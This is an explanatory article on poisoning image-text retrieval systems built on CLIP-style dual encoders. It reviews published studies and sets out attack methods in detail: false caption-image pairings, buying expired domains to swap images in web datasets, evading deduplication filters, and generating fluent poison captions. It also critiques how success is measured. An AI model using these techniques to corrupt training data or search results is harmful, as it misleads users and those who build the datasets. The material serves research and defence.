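# Poisoning image-text retrieval through its captions and images

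## How image-text retrieval works and where it can be poisoned

Image-text retrieval means finding pictures that match a sentence, or sentences that match a picture. Modern systems commonly use a dual encoder, which consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. Both networks place their embeddings in one shared space, so a program can compare a sentence with a photograph by measuring the angle between their vectors. For each query, the system searches a collection called the gallery and returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

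An attacker who can corrupt the embeddings can decide what some searches return. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who types "a lovely kid playing with a dog" into a poisoned search engine and gets hateful or violent images.

### How the two encoders learn

The standard dual encoder is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They used the text that accompanied each image online as its description instead of labelling the images by hand.

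The encoders train on batches of N image-caption pairs, which allow N² combinations of one image with one caption. In N of these, the image and caption come from the same pair, so they are matched. The other N² − N are unmatched. The encoders learn to raise the similarity of matched combinations and lower that of unmatched ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each had just over a billion unmatched combinations.

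Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)
$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image and $y_i$ the embedding of the i-th caption. The model normalises both by dividing each vector by its length, so that every vector has length one. The product $x_i\cdot y_i$ is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The i-th image and the i-th caption are a matched pair, so $x_i\cdot y_j$ with $j \neq i$ is the similarity of an unmatched pair.

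The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption for image i, out of all N captions. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to the true image for caption i, out of all N images. The loss is symmetric because it includes both. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a similar model, ALIGN, in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They write the halves as two separate losses, one for each direction of search, and add them.

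The number $t$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between close candidates. It is the inverse of what most papers call the temperature, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07, which makes $t$ about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped $t$ at 100. At the starting value, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about twice as much weight. At the cap, it gets about 150 times as much.

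Suppose a batch has two pairs, $t$ is 10, and a sheep photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to a sheep caption and 0.1 to an aeroplane caption. The model gives the sheep caption a probability of 0.88, and the penalty for that image is about 0.13. If an attacker has paired the same photograph with the aeroplane caption, that caption counts as the right answer. Its probability is only 0.12, so the penalty rises to about 2.1. Training then changes the encoders to reduce this penalty.

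The formula depends only on which images and captions were paired, not on whether a caption is true of its picture. Zhai and colleagues propose a different loss, which classifies each image-text combination in the batch separately as a match or not. A match still means only that the image and text came as a pair, so this loss would also count a false caption as a correct match for its picture.

The usual cleaning of web data does not necessarily help either. Jia and colleagues trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs of images and alt-text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. They removed pornographic images, very small or oddly shaped ones, and texts that were too long, too short, full of rare words or shared by more than ten images. None of these filters checks whether the text matches the picture, so a fluent false caption of ordinary length would pass.

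### From a query to a ranked list

After training, a user can search a gallery of images by typing a query such as "a lamb on the grass". CLIP's text encoder puts the query in lower case, splits it into word fragments and passes them through a Transformer, the network design behind most language models. A linear step then maps the output at the end of the sentence into the shared space, and the model scales the result to length one. The system has already embedded the gallery images and stored their vectors. It computes the cosine similarity between the query and every stored vector, sorts the images from highest to lowest, and shows the first few.

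Dual encoders owe much of their popularity to needing only a pass of the query through a network at search time. Other models process an image and a sentence together, with layers that relate parts of one to parts of the other, but Jia and colleagues consider them impractical for real retrieval systems because they are orders of magnitude slower.

A user can also search a gallery of captions with an image. If the user supplies a photograph of a lamb, the image encoder turns it into a vector of length one, and the system ranks the captions by the same cosine similarity. "A lamb on the grass" should come out near the top.

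Zero-shot classification, in which a model assigns an image to a category without training on labelled examples of the categories, is a small version of this search. The gallery holds one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a sheep", and the system keeps only the best match. Some evidence about poisoning image-to-text retrieval comes from this task. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses text queries for its retrieval task and covers the image-to-text direction through classification. Such results show that poisoning can match an image to the wrong category name, but they are weaker evidence about a gallery of thousands of varied captions, where many sentences compete for the top places.

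### Measuring a ranking

Three measures recur in this field. Recall@K concerns correct answers. *Hit@K* and MinRank, when researchers use them to judge an attack, concern the target items, which are the images or texts that the attacker wants users to see. Here is an invented result for the query "a lamb on the grass", with a gallery of five images, two of them targets:

| Rank | Image | Cosine similarity | Role |
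|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamb in a meadow | 0.31 | correct |
| 2 | Aeroplane on a runway | 0.29 | target |
| 3 | Dog on a lawn | 0.24 | neither |
| 4 | Aeroplane in flight | 0.22 | target |
| 5 | Sheep in a barn | 0.20 | correct |

Recall has two definitions. *VSE++* (2017), a paper on image-caption search, uses the share of queries whose most relevant item appears in the first K results. If that item is the lamb in the meadow, Recall@1 is 1. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) uses the share of all relevant items that appear in the first K results, averaged over queries. By that definition, Recall@1 is 0.5, and recall stays at 0.5 until K reaches 5.

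Hit@K is the share of queries with at least one target item in the first K results. MinRank is the rank of the highest-placed target, averaged over queries. In the table, Hit@1 is 0, Hit@2 is 1 and MinRank is 2. If a second query put an aeroplane in first place, Hit@1 over the two queries would be 0.5 and MinRank would be 1.5. A lower MinRank means a stronger attack. Yang and colleagues also use Hit@K to measure a model's ordinary accuracy, with the correct item in place of the target, so a high value can mean either a strong attack or an accurate model.

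The toy ranking shows that an attack can succeed without displacing correct results. Recall@1, as *VSE++* defines it, is perfect here, yet an aeroplane ranks second. A raw score also means little without a baseline. If these five images were shuffled at random, the better-placed aeroplane would have an average rank of exactly 2, and Hit@2 would be 0.7, so the apparent success in the table is about what chance would give. Chance hits are rarer in larger galleries and more common with more target items, so an attack's score should be compared with a baseline on the same gallery with the same targets.

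Scores for the two search directions are not comparable. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, Jia and colleagues report that CLIP ranks a correct caption first for 58.4% of image queries but the correct image first for only 37.8% of text queries. Part of the gap probably comes from the data, since each image has five correct captions but each caption has only one correct image. The labels also omit many correct matches, so recall on MS-COCO counts many good results as errors. For *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) had people check matches proposed by models, and ended up with 8.47 times as many correct images and 3.58 times as many correct captions as the original labels.

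### Three points of entry

An attacker can poison an image-text retrieval system through its training pairs, its gallery, or the weights of a model that other people download. These routes require quite different capabilities.

In training-data poisoning, the attacker adds false image-text pairs to the data and waits for someone to train on them. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a small number of samples online, for example through social media, but does not control training or know the model's architecture or settings. They poison the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Yao and colleagues study the original training run, with between 1 and 10,000 false samples, and their attacker cannot be sure that the samples will end up in the dataset.

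*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to remove that uncertainty. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures for themselves. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address. The attacker can read the captions in the public list and use them to choose domains, but cannot change them. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of about 408 million. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none in LAION-400M, though the copies they checked dated from 2021 and 2022.

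**Gallery items.** In gallery poisoning, the attacker uploads a crafted item to the searched collection and leaves the encoders unchanged. This is easy wherever users supply the content, as on social media or in product listings. Zhang and colleagues study adversarial hubs, which are images with small changes that bring them close to very many queries. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the gallery, but does need the encoder's weights, a similar public model to practise on, or the ability to send the encoder many inputs and observe the results. The attacker also needs a sample of likely queries. Zhang and colleagues used 100 for hubs aimed at every kind of search, and a few dozen or so for hubs aimed at one concept.

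**Released weights.** Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, consider an attacker who alters a CLIP model before publishing it, but afterwards controls neither the software around the model nor the gallery. This attacker knows the model completely and does not depend on web crawlers collecting poisoned data, but must get someone to adopt the model. The altered model can only promote items already in the gallery. The attacker usually plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word in the query. The attacker must then also get the trigger into the input.

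### Which half of the pair is false

An attacker can poison training data on the text side, by keeping an image and giving it a false or altered caption, or on the image side, by keeping a caption and giving it a false or altered image. Yao and colleagues replace captions, while the expired-domain attack changes only images.

A mismatched pair does not show whether the attacker replaced the caption or the image. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane with the caption "a lamb on the grass" could result from either change. The pair is the same in both cases, so the training loss treats it identically. Yang and colleagues describe their sheep-to-aeroplane attack as mapping texts to the wrong images, while Yao and colleagues describe giving images the wrong texts, but both attacks produce pairs of the same form.

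The distinction still matters for what the attacker must control, and it can affect what remains in the data. Yang and colleagues add their false pairs to a clean dataset, so the correct sheep pairs remain and counteract them. When the owner of an expired domain swaps a picture, the correct pair disappears from every later download. To tell the two forms apart, an investigator needs a record from before the change, such as a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) taken when someone first listed the image. Whether the falsehood entered through the image or the caption does not determine which encoder carries the attack, as Xiang and colleagues found for text-side poisoning.

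### What the attacker wants

Most of these attacks aim to make searches for one concept, such as sheep, return the target items. They also aim to leave all other searches intact, because a search engine that fails everywhere will soon attract attention. Zhang and colleagues also consider attackers who don't mind disrupting other searches, because they want spam to appear for every query or want to make the search useless.

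Researchers usually test the second aim by comparing average retrieval accuracy before and after the attack, but this test is rather easy to pass. Yang and colleagues' MS-COCO test set has 78 classes with 50 images each, so if every search for one class failed, the average would fall by at most about 1.3 percentage points. A stable average rules out general damage to the model, but it could easily miss harm to a few neighbouring concepts, such as goats in an attack on sheep.

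## Pairing one concept's captions with another concept's images

Research on poisoned image-text retrieval begins with Yang and colleagues, who released their work in 2022 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. Carlini and Terzis had already poisoned models like CLIP, but mainly to make them misclassify images. Yang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could also corrupt text searches. In their method, the attacker attaches ordinary captions about one concept to ordinary photographs of another and adds the pairs to the training data. Later researchers still compare their attacks with this one. Yao and colleagues, for example, use it as the baseline for their own poisoning method.

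### Building the false pairs

The attacker chooses a queried concept A, such as sheep, and a target concept B, such as aeroplanes, then pairs captions about A with images of B. Each caption and each image looks normal by itself, and only the pairing is wrong.

In the single-image attack, the attacker wants one particular photograph $x^*$ to appear whenever someone searches for A. The set of poisoned pairs is

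$$
D_p=\{(t,x^*) : t\in T_A^{\text{train}}\}
$$

where $T_A^{\text{train}}$ is a set of training captions about A. The same photograph therefore enters the data many times, each time with a different caption about sheep.

In the class attack, the attacker wants searches for A to return images of B in general, and so pairs the captions with many photographs:

$$
D_p=\{(t,x) : t\in T_A^{\text{train}},\ x\in X_B^{\text{train}}\}
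$$

Here $X_B^{\text{train}}$ is a set of training images of B. The multi-class attack combines several such goals. For example, an attacker might add one batch of false pairs that links sheep captions to aeroplane images and sofa captions to bird images.

The class attack is harder than the single-image attack because the model has to generalise to both new captions and new images. In the single-image attack, the search phrases are new, but the target photograph was in the training data, so it is enough for that photograph's embedding to end up near captions about sheep. In the class attack, neither the test captions nor the aeroplane photographs in the gallery were in the training data, so the model must have learned a general link between captions about sheep and photographs of aeroplanes.

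None of these attacks needs a trigger. The captions use varied words, such as "sheep" and "lamb", in natural sentences, so an ordinary search can set off the planted behaviour.

### The setup

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, in batches of 128 pairs. They used the ViT-B/32 version, whose image encoder is a Transformer that processes a picture as a grid of square patches. The attacker does not know any of these details.

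Their smaller dataset, Flickr-PASCAL, combines two collections of captioned photographs. Flickr30k supplies 31,873 images without category labels, and PASCAL supplies 1,000 images in 20 labelled classes of 50. Half of the PASCAL images went into the training data, and the other 500 became the test gallery, which includes 25 photographs of aeroplanes and 25 of sheep. Each photograph has five captions, so there are 125 test captions about sheep.

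Yang and colleagues added 125 false pairs, which they count as 25 samples, to make searches for sheep return aeroplanes. These made up 0.08% of the training pairs, or about one false pair in every ten batches. But PASCAL's training half has 25 sheep photographs with 125 captions, so there was one false sheep pair for each labelled correct one. Flickr30k may contain more sheep, but nobody has labelled them.

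### Sheep searches that return aeroplanes

The table gives the results on Flickr-PASCAL, with the number of queries out of 125 in brackets.

| Attack | Condition | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Baseline | 0.000 (0) | 0.032 (4) | 0.032 (4) | 79.2 |
| Single image | Poisoned | 0.320 (40) | 0.928 (116) | 0.968 (121) | 2.2 |
| Class | Baseline | 0.024 (3) | 0.088 (11) | 0.200 (25) | 51.0 |
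| Class | Poisoned | 0.280 (35) | 0.864 (108) | 0.936 (117) | 2.2 |

The introduction to the published paper gives Hit@5 for the single-image attack as 0.918, which cannot be right because 0.918 of 125 captions is not a whole number. The results table gives 0.928, which is 116 of the 125.

The researchers appear to have counted first place as rank 0 when calculating MinRank. In the class attack, the best-placed aeroplane is first for 35 queries, in places two to five for 73, in places six to ten for nine, and lower for eight. Even if every one of these aeroplanes were at the top of its range, the average place would be 2.58, which is higher than the reported MinRank of 2.19. Counting from 0 would explain the difference, and the best aeroplane would then have come, on average, slightly below third place.

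A user who typed a sheep caption into the poisoned system and looked at the first ten results would nearly always see at least one aeroplane. An aeroplane came first in only 28% of searches. Hit@10 doesn't measure how many of the ten results were aeroplanes.

Yang and colleagues describe the baseline as the same number of test captions drawn at random, so it covers every class and includes a few captions about aeroplanes. A more direct comparison would be sheep captions on a clean model. The closest run to that kept both encoders frozen, which amounts to using the original CLIP, and put an aeroplane in the top ten for only 4 of 125 queries. Measuring against the stated baseline of 25 therefore probably understates the effect of the attack.

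If the 500 images were in random order, at least one of the 25 aeroplanes would reach the top ten in about 40% of searches, and the single-image attack's target would do so in only 2%. The class attack's baseline is below 40% because a working model ranks aeroplanes lower when a caption is about something else. After poisoning, the two attacks have similar scores, but these understate how much harder the single-image attack was, because it had only one image to promote while the class attack could succeed with any of 25.

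Yang and colleagues repeated the class attack five times. Hit@10 was stable, with a mean of 0.958 and a standard deviation of 0.017. Hit@1 averaged 0.208, with a standard deviation of 0.065, so the 0.280 in the table came from a rather favourable run.

### Weaker results on MS-COCO

On MS-COCO, the researchers linked boat captions to dog photographs. They used 1,420 false pairs. These made up about 0.24% of the training data, three times the rate on Flickr-PASCAL. The gallery had 3,900 images, 50 of which showed dogs. The 50 boat images supplied 250 test captions.

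| Attack | Condition | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Baseline | 0.000 (0) | 0.020 (5) | 0.036 (9) | 153.9 |
| Single image | Poisoned | 0.016 (4) | 0.472 (118) | 0.784 (196) | 12.7 |
| Class | Baseline | 0.024 (6) | 0.072 (18) | 0.116 (29) | 123.1 |
| Class | Poisoned | 0.012 (3) | 0.212 (53) | 0.516 (129) | 15.3 |

A user would rarely notice anything wrong with the top result. In the class attack, a dog came first for 3 of 250 boat queries, which is what a random order would give. The baseline was slightly higher, at 6 queries, perhaps because a random set of captions includes some about dogs. The attack is obvious further down the page. About half of the searches had a dog among the first ten results, compared with 12% in a random order, and 82% had one among the first twenty. The single-image attack brought its chosen dog photograph into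 the first ten results in 78% of searches.

Much of the gap between the datasets comes from gallery size. Ten places in the ranking are 2% of the PASCAL gallery but about 0.26% of the MS-COCO one. The single-image attack allows a fairly clean comparison because each gallery has one target. On average, the target ranked about third out of 500 on PASCAL and about fourteenth out of 3,900 on MS-COCO, so it rose higher on MS-COCO relative to gallery size. Someone who looks only at the first five results would still find the MS-COCO attack much weaker.

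The labels may also have contributed. Many MS-COCO photographs show several kinds of object, and Yang and colleagues picked one kind at random as the image's class. A "boat" caption could therefore come from a picture of a beach with a boat in the distance, and might not mention the boat. They checked a sample of the labels and found them reasonable, but did not test how much the labelling affected the attack.

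They tested whether the attack depends on having five captions per image. With only one caption per image and the other settings unchanged, Hit@10 for the class attack was about the same on Flickr-PASCAL, at 0.944, and rose from 0.516 to 0.712 on MS-COCO. They do not explain the rise.

### Two goals at once

The multi-class attack had two goals on each dataset. The total poisoning rate was 0.16% on Flickr-PASCAL and 0.52% on MS-COCO, roughly double the rates for attacks with one goal.

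| Dataset | Goal | Hit@1, baseline → poisoned | Hit@10, baseline → poisoned | MinRank, baseline → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep to aeroplane | 0.048 → 0.352 | 0.216 → 0.976 | 46.6 → 2.2 |
| Flickr-PASCAL | Sofa to bird | 0.048 → 0.008 | 0.208 → 0.552 | 33.9 → 12.8 |
| MS-COCO | Boat to dog | 0.020 → 0.016 | 0.120 → 0.604 | 125.4 → 13.9 |
| MS-COCO | Zebra to train | 0.012 → 0.012 | 0.032 → 0.516 | 288.5 → 12.8 |

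Adding a second goal did not weaken the first. The sheep and boat attacks both scored slightly higher together than alone, although the differences may be due to chance. One attacker could therefore redirect several unrelated searches in a single round of poisoning, at least when the number of false pairs grows with the number of goals.

The attack on sofas was much less effective. A bird reached the top ten in 55% of sofa searches, compared with about 40% for a random order, and came first in only one of 125 searches. Yang and colleagues count this goal as a success because it beats their baseline, but a user would see a modest effect. They do not give scores for sofa to bird alone, so it is hard to tell whether the second goal made this pair difficult or it would have been difficult anyway.

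### Effects on ordinary searches

Yang and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy, as Hit@10 for the correct item across the test data.

| Dataset | Search direction | Clean | Single image | Class | Multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL | Image to text | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| Flickr-PASCAL | Text to image | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.954 |
| MS-COCO | Image to text | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
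| MS-COCO | Text to image | 0.836 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.859 |

The largest drop is 2.6 percentage points, for the multi-class attack on Flickr-PASCAL. On MS-COCO, all three poisoned models did better than the clean one, by two to three points. False captions are unlikely to have caused the improvement. The clean training run may have been a little worse than usual, and if runs vary by that much, these scores cannot show small amounts of damage.

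Judging by the Flickr-PASCAL scores, most sheep searches probably still returned the correct sheep photograph after the class attack, with aeroplanes mixed in. Sheep captions make up about 5% of the test captions. If the attack had pushed the correct photograph out of the top ten every time, the text-to-image score should have fallen by nearly five points, unless other searches improved. It fell by 0.3. This estimate is rough because the researchers averaged the scores over batches of images, and the correct photograph is easier to find in a batch than in the full gallery.

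### Which concepts are easy to link

Sheep to aeroplane could have been a lucky choice, so Yang and colleagues ran the class attack on all 380 pairs of different classes from PASCAL's 20. In most cases MinRank was around 10, meaning that the best target image came about eleventh. In a random order, the best of 25 targets would come about nineteenth. The attack works for most pairs, but sheep to aeroplane is one of the easier ones.

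The main exception was the "person" class, whose images the attack had trouble retrieving whatever the queried concept was. Yang and colleagues found people in many training photographs with other labels. One "chair" image shows several people sitting together, and its captions describe the people without mentioning a chair. A "potted plant" image shows a wedding party in a church.

They argue that these pictures dilute the poison. The training data has far more correct pairs about people than the number labelled "person", so a fixed number of false pairs competes with more correct ones. This is plausible, although they did not test it by adding more false pairs for this class. The scoring may also contribute, because only images labelled "person" count as targets. If a poisoned search for sheep returned the wedding party, Hit@K and MinRank would treat it as a miss. The attack on "person"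 could therefore be somewhat more successful than its measured score.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that related concepts may be easier to link, since some pictures contain both. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) followed up this idea in *MP-Nav*. They argue that choosing concept pairs and training examples at random often makes the attack weak, because the many correct examples dilute the false ones. Their method selects concepts with similar meanings, along with examples that should keep their effect during training, and they report significantly stronger attacks. Such attacks are also harder to catch by looking for absurd search results, since users are less likely to notice a swap between similar concepts than aeroplanes among sheep.

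### Other datasets and models

In the main experiments, the false pairs used captions and images from the same collections as the test items. A real attacker may not have data that matches so closely. Yang and colleagues tested a less closely matched case by poisoning a model on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with short descriptions of individual regions, and then searching the PASCAL gallery for sheep.

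Visual Genome has no class labels for whole images, so the researchers assigned classes by searching its descriptions for keywords. A description with "sheep", "lamb" or "goat" counted as sheep, and one with "plane" or "jet" counted as aeroplane. Despite these crude categories, Hit@10 rose from 0.232 to 0.960 and MinRank fell from 35.1 to 2.0. At Hit@5, the attack succeeded on 110 of the 125 sheep queries, two more than with the model poisoned on Flickr-PASCAL. The attacker therefore does not need training examples from the gallery that users will search. But both collections consist of everyday photographs with plain English descriptions, so the result may not hold for data such as medical scans or product listings.

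MinRank was similar for three CLIP models, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the much larger ViT-L/14, which supports the assumption that an attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Longer queries slightly weakened the single-image attack. When the researchers tripled the length of the sheep captions, Hit@5 fell from 0.920 to 0.856. But they lengthened the captions by repeating the same words, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on long, detailed searches.

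Ishmam and Thomas (2024) repeated the attack in *Semantic Shield* to test a defence. They used different image and text encoders and trained for 30 epochs instead of 10. On MS-COCO, they paired dog images with boat captions at the same poisoning rate of about 0.24%. Without a defence, Hit@10 was 82%, compared with 52% for Yang and colleagues. When they added a second goal, which paired train images with zebra captions, Hit@10 was above 97% for both. The attack works outside the original experiment, but the model and the length of training both changed, so it is unclear which made it stronger.

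### The missing direction

Yang and colleagues measured the success of their attacks only for text queries that return images. They tested image queries to see whether the model still worked normally, but they never checked whether a poisoned model given an aeroplane photograph would return captions about sheep.

Such a result would be plausible, because moving an aeroplane photograph closer to sheep captions also moves those captions closer to the photograph. But when the photograph is the query, a sheep caption has to rank above accurate descriptions of the aeroplane, so a high Hit@10 for text queries doesn't reliably predict Hit@10 for image queries.

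The scores in the repeat by Ishmam and Thomas could refer to either text-to-image or image-to-text retrieval. They define success as a boat caption retrieving dog images, which is a text query, but in their results they describe testing with 100 poisoned images.

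## Attaching false captions to a chosen image

Yang and colleagues measured whether text queries return the wrong images. The opposite search ranks captions for a given image, and most evidence about poisoning it comes from experiments that researchers call image classification. In these experiments, the attacker pairs one chosen photograph with many captions about something else, trying to make the model match it with the wrong category name.

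### One photograph, many captions

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of poisoning in models like CLIP. The attacker chooses an image and a false class, such as basketball, then pairs the image with many captions about that class. The goal is for the image, used as a query, to match a description of the false class. Yang and colleagues later built their single-image attack from the same kind of pairs, but they wanted a text query to return the image.

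The attacker can find captions by searching a dataset for the word "basketball". The search returns some good captions, such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", and some misleading ones, such as a description of a basketball hoop outside a rural home. Carlini and Terzis found that the attack works anyway, because most of the captions fit. The attacker can also use the 80 sentence templates that OpenAI wrote for testing CLIP, which produce captions such as "a photo of a basketball" and "a toy basketball".

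The false captions need to vary. If they were all the same, training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's embedding and leaving the latter where it was. With many different captions, it is simpler to move the image's embedding.

Dataset builders often remove duplicates, which could filter out an image that an attacker repeats many times. Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker can get past a filter for exact copies by adding a little noise to the pixels or changing a few words in the captions, and they report that this does not weaken the attack.

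### Classification as a search for captions

Zero-shot classification is a search over a gallery with one description per category. The model gives an image $x$ the label

$$
\text{label}(x)=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,C\}} f(x)\cdot g(t_i)
$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder, $t_i$ is the description of category $i$, and $C$ is the number of categories. CLIP users often represent each category by the average embedding of several descriptions, but the ranking works the same way.

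The attack succeeds if the false label ranks first. The attack success rate in these experiments is therefore Hit@1 for image queries, with one target item in the gallery. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, so a random ranking would succeed 0.1% of the time.

A list of labels is an unusual gallery because only a few of ImageNet's categories are likely to suit any one picture. A gallery of ordinary captions would contain more accurate descriptions that a false caption would have to outrank, but it might also contain many captions about basketball, and the attacker would need only one of them to rank first. Hit@1 on such a gallery could therefore be lower or higher than the classification score.

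The success rate also doesn't measure how close failed attacks came to succeeding. An attack that ranks the false label second counts as a failure, even though a user looking at ten results would see that label. Neither Carlini and Terzis nor Yao and colleagues report Hit@5 or MinRank for this attack.

### Three false pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on two datasets. Conceptual Captions (CC3M) has about 3 million captioned images from the web, and their subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, has 15 million. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, an older type of network than the Transformers in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They trained each model for 30 epochs.

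For each attack, they drew a random image from the CC3M validation set and a random ImageNet class, then added between 1 and 512 false pairs. They trained 32 models in total for this test, rather than 32 for each number of false pairs, because they could poison several images in the same model.

Three false pairs among the 3 million in CC3M made the model give the chosen image the false label about 40% of the time. On YFCC, 15 false pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoned models had no statistically significant loss of ordinary classification accuracy.

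Some features of the test probably made the attack easier. The chosen images came from a validation set, so the models did not train on them with their correct captions. ImageNet's labels also might not have included a good description of them. If the chosen image showed a wedding speech, for example, few other labels might have matched it well enough to outrank the false one.

Carlini and Terzis also appear to have used CLIP's test templates as false captions. When they move on to backdoors, they write that they no longer use a caption set that assumes knowledge of these templates, which implies that they did earlier. If so, the models trained on the chosen image paired with some of the same sentences that the test later ranked. The 40% would then partly reflect memorised pairs, and captions the model had never seen would be a harder test.

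### The trouble with borrowed captions

Yao and colleagues try to write better false captions in *ToxicTextCLIP* (NeurIPS 2025). They focus on text partly because captions usually survive copying between websites, while compression and cropping can destroy a pattern in an image's pixels.

They argue that a caption borrowed from another class often contains details that work against the attack, such as "casual young girl leaning on an opened refrigerator". Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a bicycle to match the word "refrigerator" and attaches this caption to it. Training would bring the photograph closer to descriptions of refrigerators, but also to descriptions of girls and of people leaning on things. The next borrowed caption might mention a garage or a party, so part of the effect of each false pair is unrelated to refrigerators.

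Many classes also have too few captions. Yao and colleagues searched a collection of about a million captions and found that more than half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than 30 each. Even when a word appears in enough captions, its contexts can be unhelpful. For "bucket" and "hare", most of the captions they found had backgrounds only weakly related to the class.

To deal with these problems, ToxicTextCLIP first ranks the existing captions by how well their backgrounds suit the false class, then generates new captions from the best ones. The attacker does both with a public CLIP model and needs no access to the model under attack.

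### Separating the object from its background

The program tries many shortened versions of each caption and uses CLIP to evaluate them, because it has no list of which words name the object and which describe the background.

For every caption about the false class $B$, the program creates every version it can by deleting up to a fixed number of words. The refrigerator caption has eight words, so with a limit of four deletions there are 162 shortened versions, but a 20-word caption with a limit of eight has about 264,000. Yao and colleagues tried limits of 4, 8 and 12 and found that higher limits made the attack more successful but slower to prepare.

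The program also computes a vector $Z_B$ to represent the class itself. It puts the class name into CLIP's templates, as in "a bad photo of a refrigerator", embeds the sentences and averages the embeddings. The average hardly changes once there are at least 20 templates.

It then chooses the shortened version $S^*$ with the highest score:

$$
S^{*}=\arg\max_{S}\Big[\cos\big(g(S),f(x_B)\big)-\cos\big(g(S),Z_B\big)\Big]
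$$

Here $x_B$ is the caption's original picture, which in this example shows the girl and the refrigerator. The first term is high if the remaining words still describe that picture. The second term lowers the score if they still refer to the class. The highest-scoring text should therefore describe everything in the picture except the refrigerator.

The values in this example are invented. Deleting "casual young girl" leaves "leaning on an opened refrigerator", which has a similarity of 0.25 to the picture and 0.78 to the class, so its score is 0.25 − 0.78 = −0.53. Deleting "opened refrigerator" leaves "casual young girl leaning on an", which has similarities of 0.22 and 0.55, so its score is −0.33. The program would choose the second fragment because its score is higher, and treat that text as the background. The fragment isn't grammatical, but the program only needs to embed it with CLIP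 and never uses it as a caption.

Finally, the program ranks the original, complete captions by $\cos(g(S^*),Z_B)$, the similarity of their backgrounds to the class. The program earlier searched for words unlike the class to remove the object's name, and the ranking then favours captions whose remaining words still suggest the object. Kitchen cabinets suggest a refrigerator much more strongly than a girl leaning on something does, so a caption about a kitchen would rank higher.

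### Generating new captions

The second stage turns the best captions into a larger and more varied set. The program embeds a caption and adds 0.3 times the embedding of its original picture, which keeps the new text close to what the picture shows. A small Transformer, which Yao and colleagues trained to turn embeddings back into sentences, then writes new captions. It also receives the embeddings of individual picture patches, so it can mention objects that the original caption left out.

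Language models often produce several near-copies of the same sentence. To avoid this, the program uses diverse beam search, which builds several groups of candidate sentences at once and penalises a group for repeating the words of another. It then selects captions one at a time, adding the candidate that shares the fewest words with those already in the set. The new captions can go back into the collection for another round of ranking and generation.

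One generated caption describes a refrigerator as "best positioned in the kitchen, flanked by dish cabinets on either side". Yao and colleagues report a similarity of 87.72 between this caption and the refrigerator class, compared with 75.30 for the caption about the girl. The generated text also has lower perplexity than the original web captions (409 compared with 755), meaning it is more predictable to a language model. A filter for clumsy or garbled text would probably not single it out.

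This process doesn't use the bicycle photograph, so an attacker could prepare a set of refrigerator captions once and attach them to any image.

### Results for single images

Yao and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch for 10 epochs, using 1 million pairs from either CC3M or YFCC. The models had a ResNet-50 image encoder. The attacker prepared the captions with a different CLIP model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

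The researchers picked 24 images at random, gave each a random ImageNet class as its false class, and attached 35 captions to each image. If all 840 false pairs went into the same training run, the poisoning rate was about 0.08%. For comparison, they attacked with existing captions, using Yang and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Captions | Images with the false label | Success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
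|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | No attack | 0 of 24 | 0% | 33.43% |
| CC3M | Existing captions | 15 of 24 | 62.50% | 31.52% |
| CC3M | ToxicTextCLIP | 23 of 24 | 95.83% | 32.23% |
| YFCC | No attack | 0 of 24 | 0% | 11.01% |
| YFCC | Existing captions | 16 of 24 | 66.67% | 9.49% |
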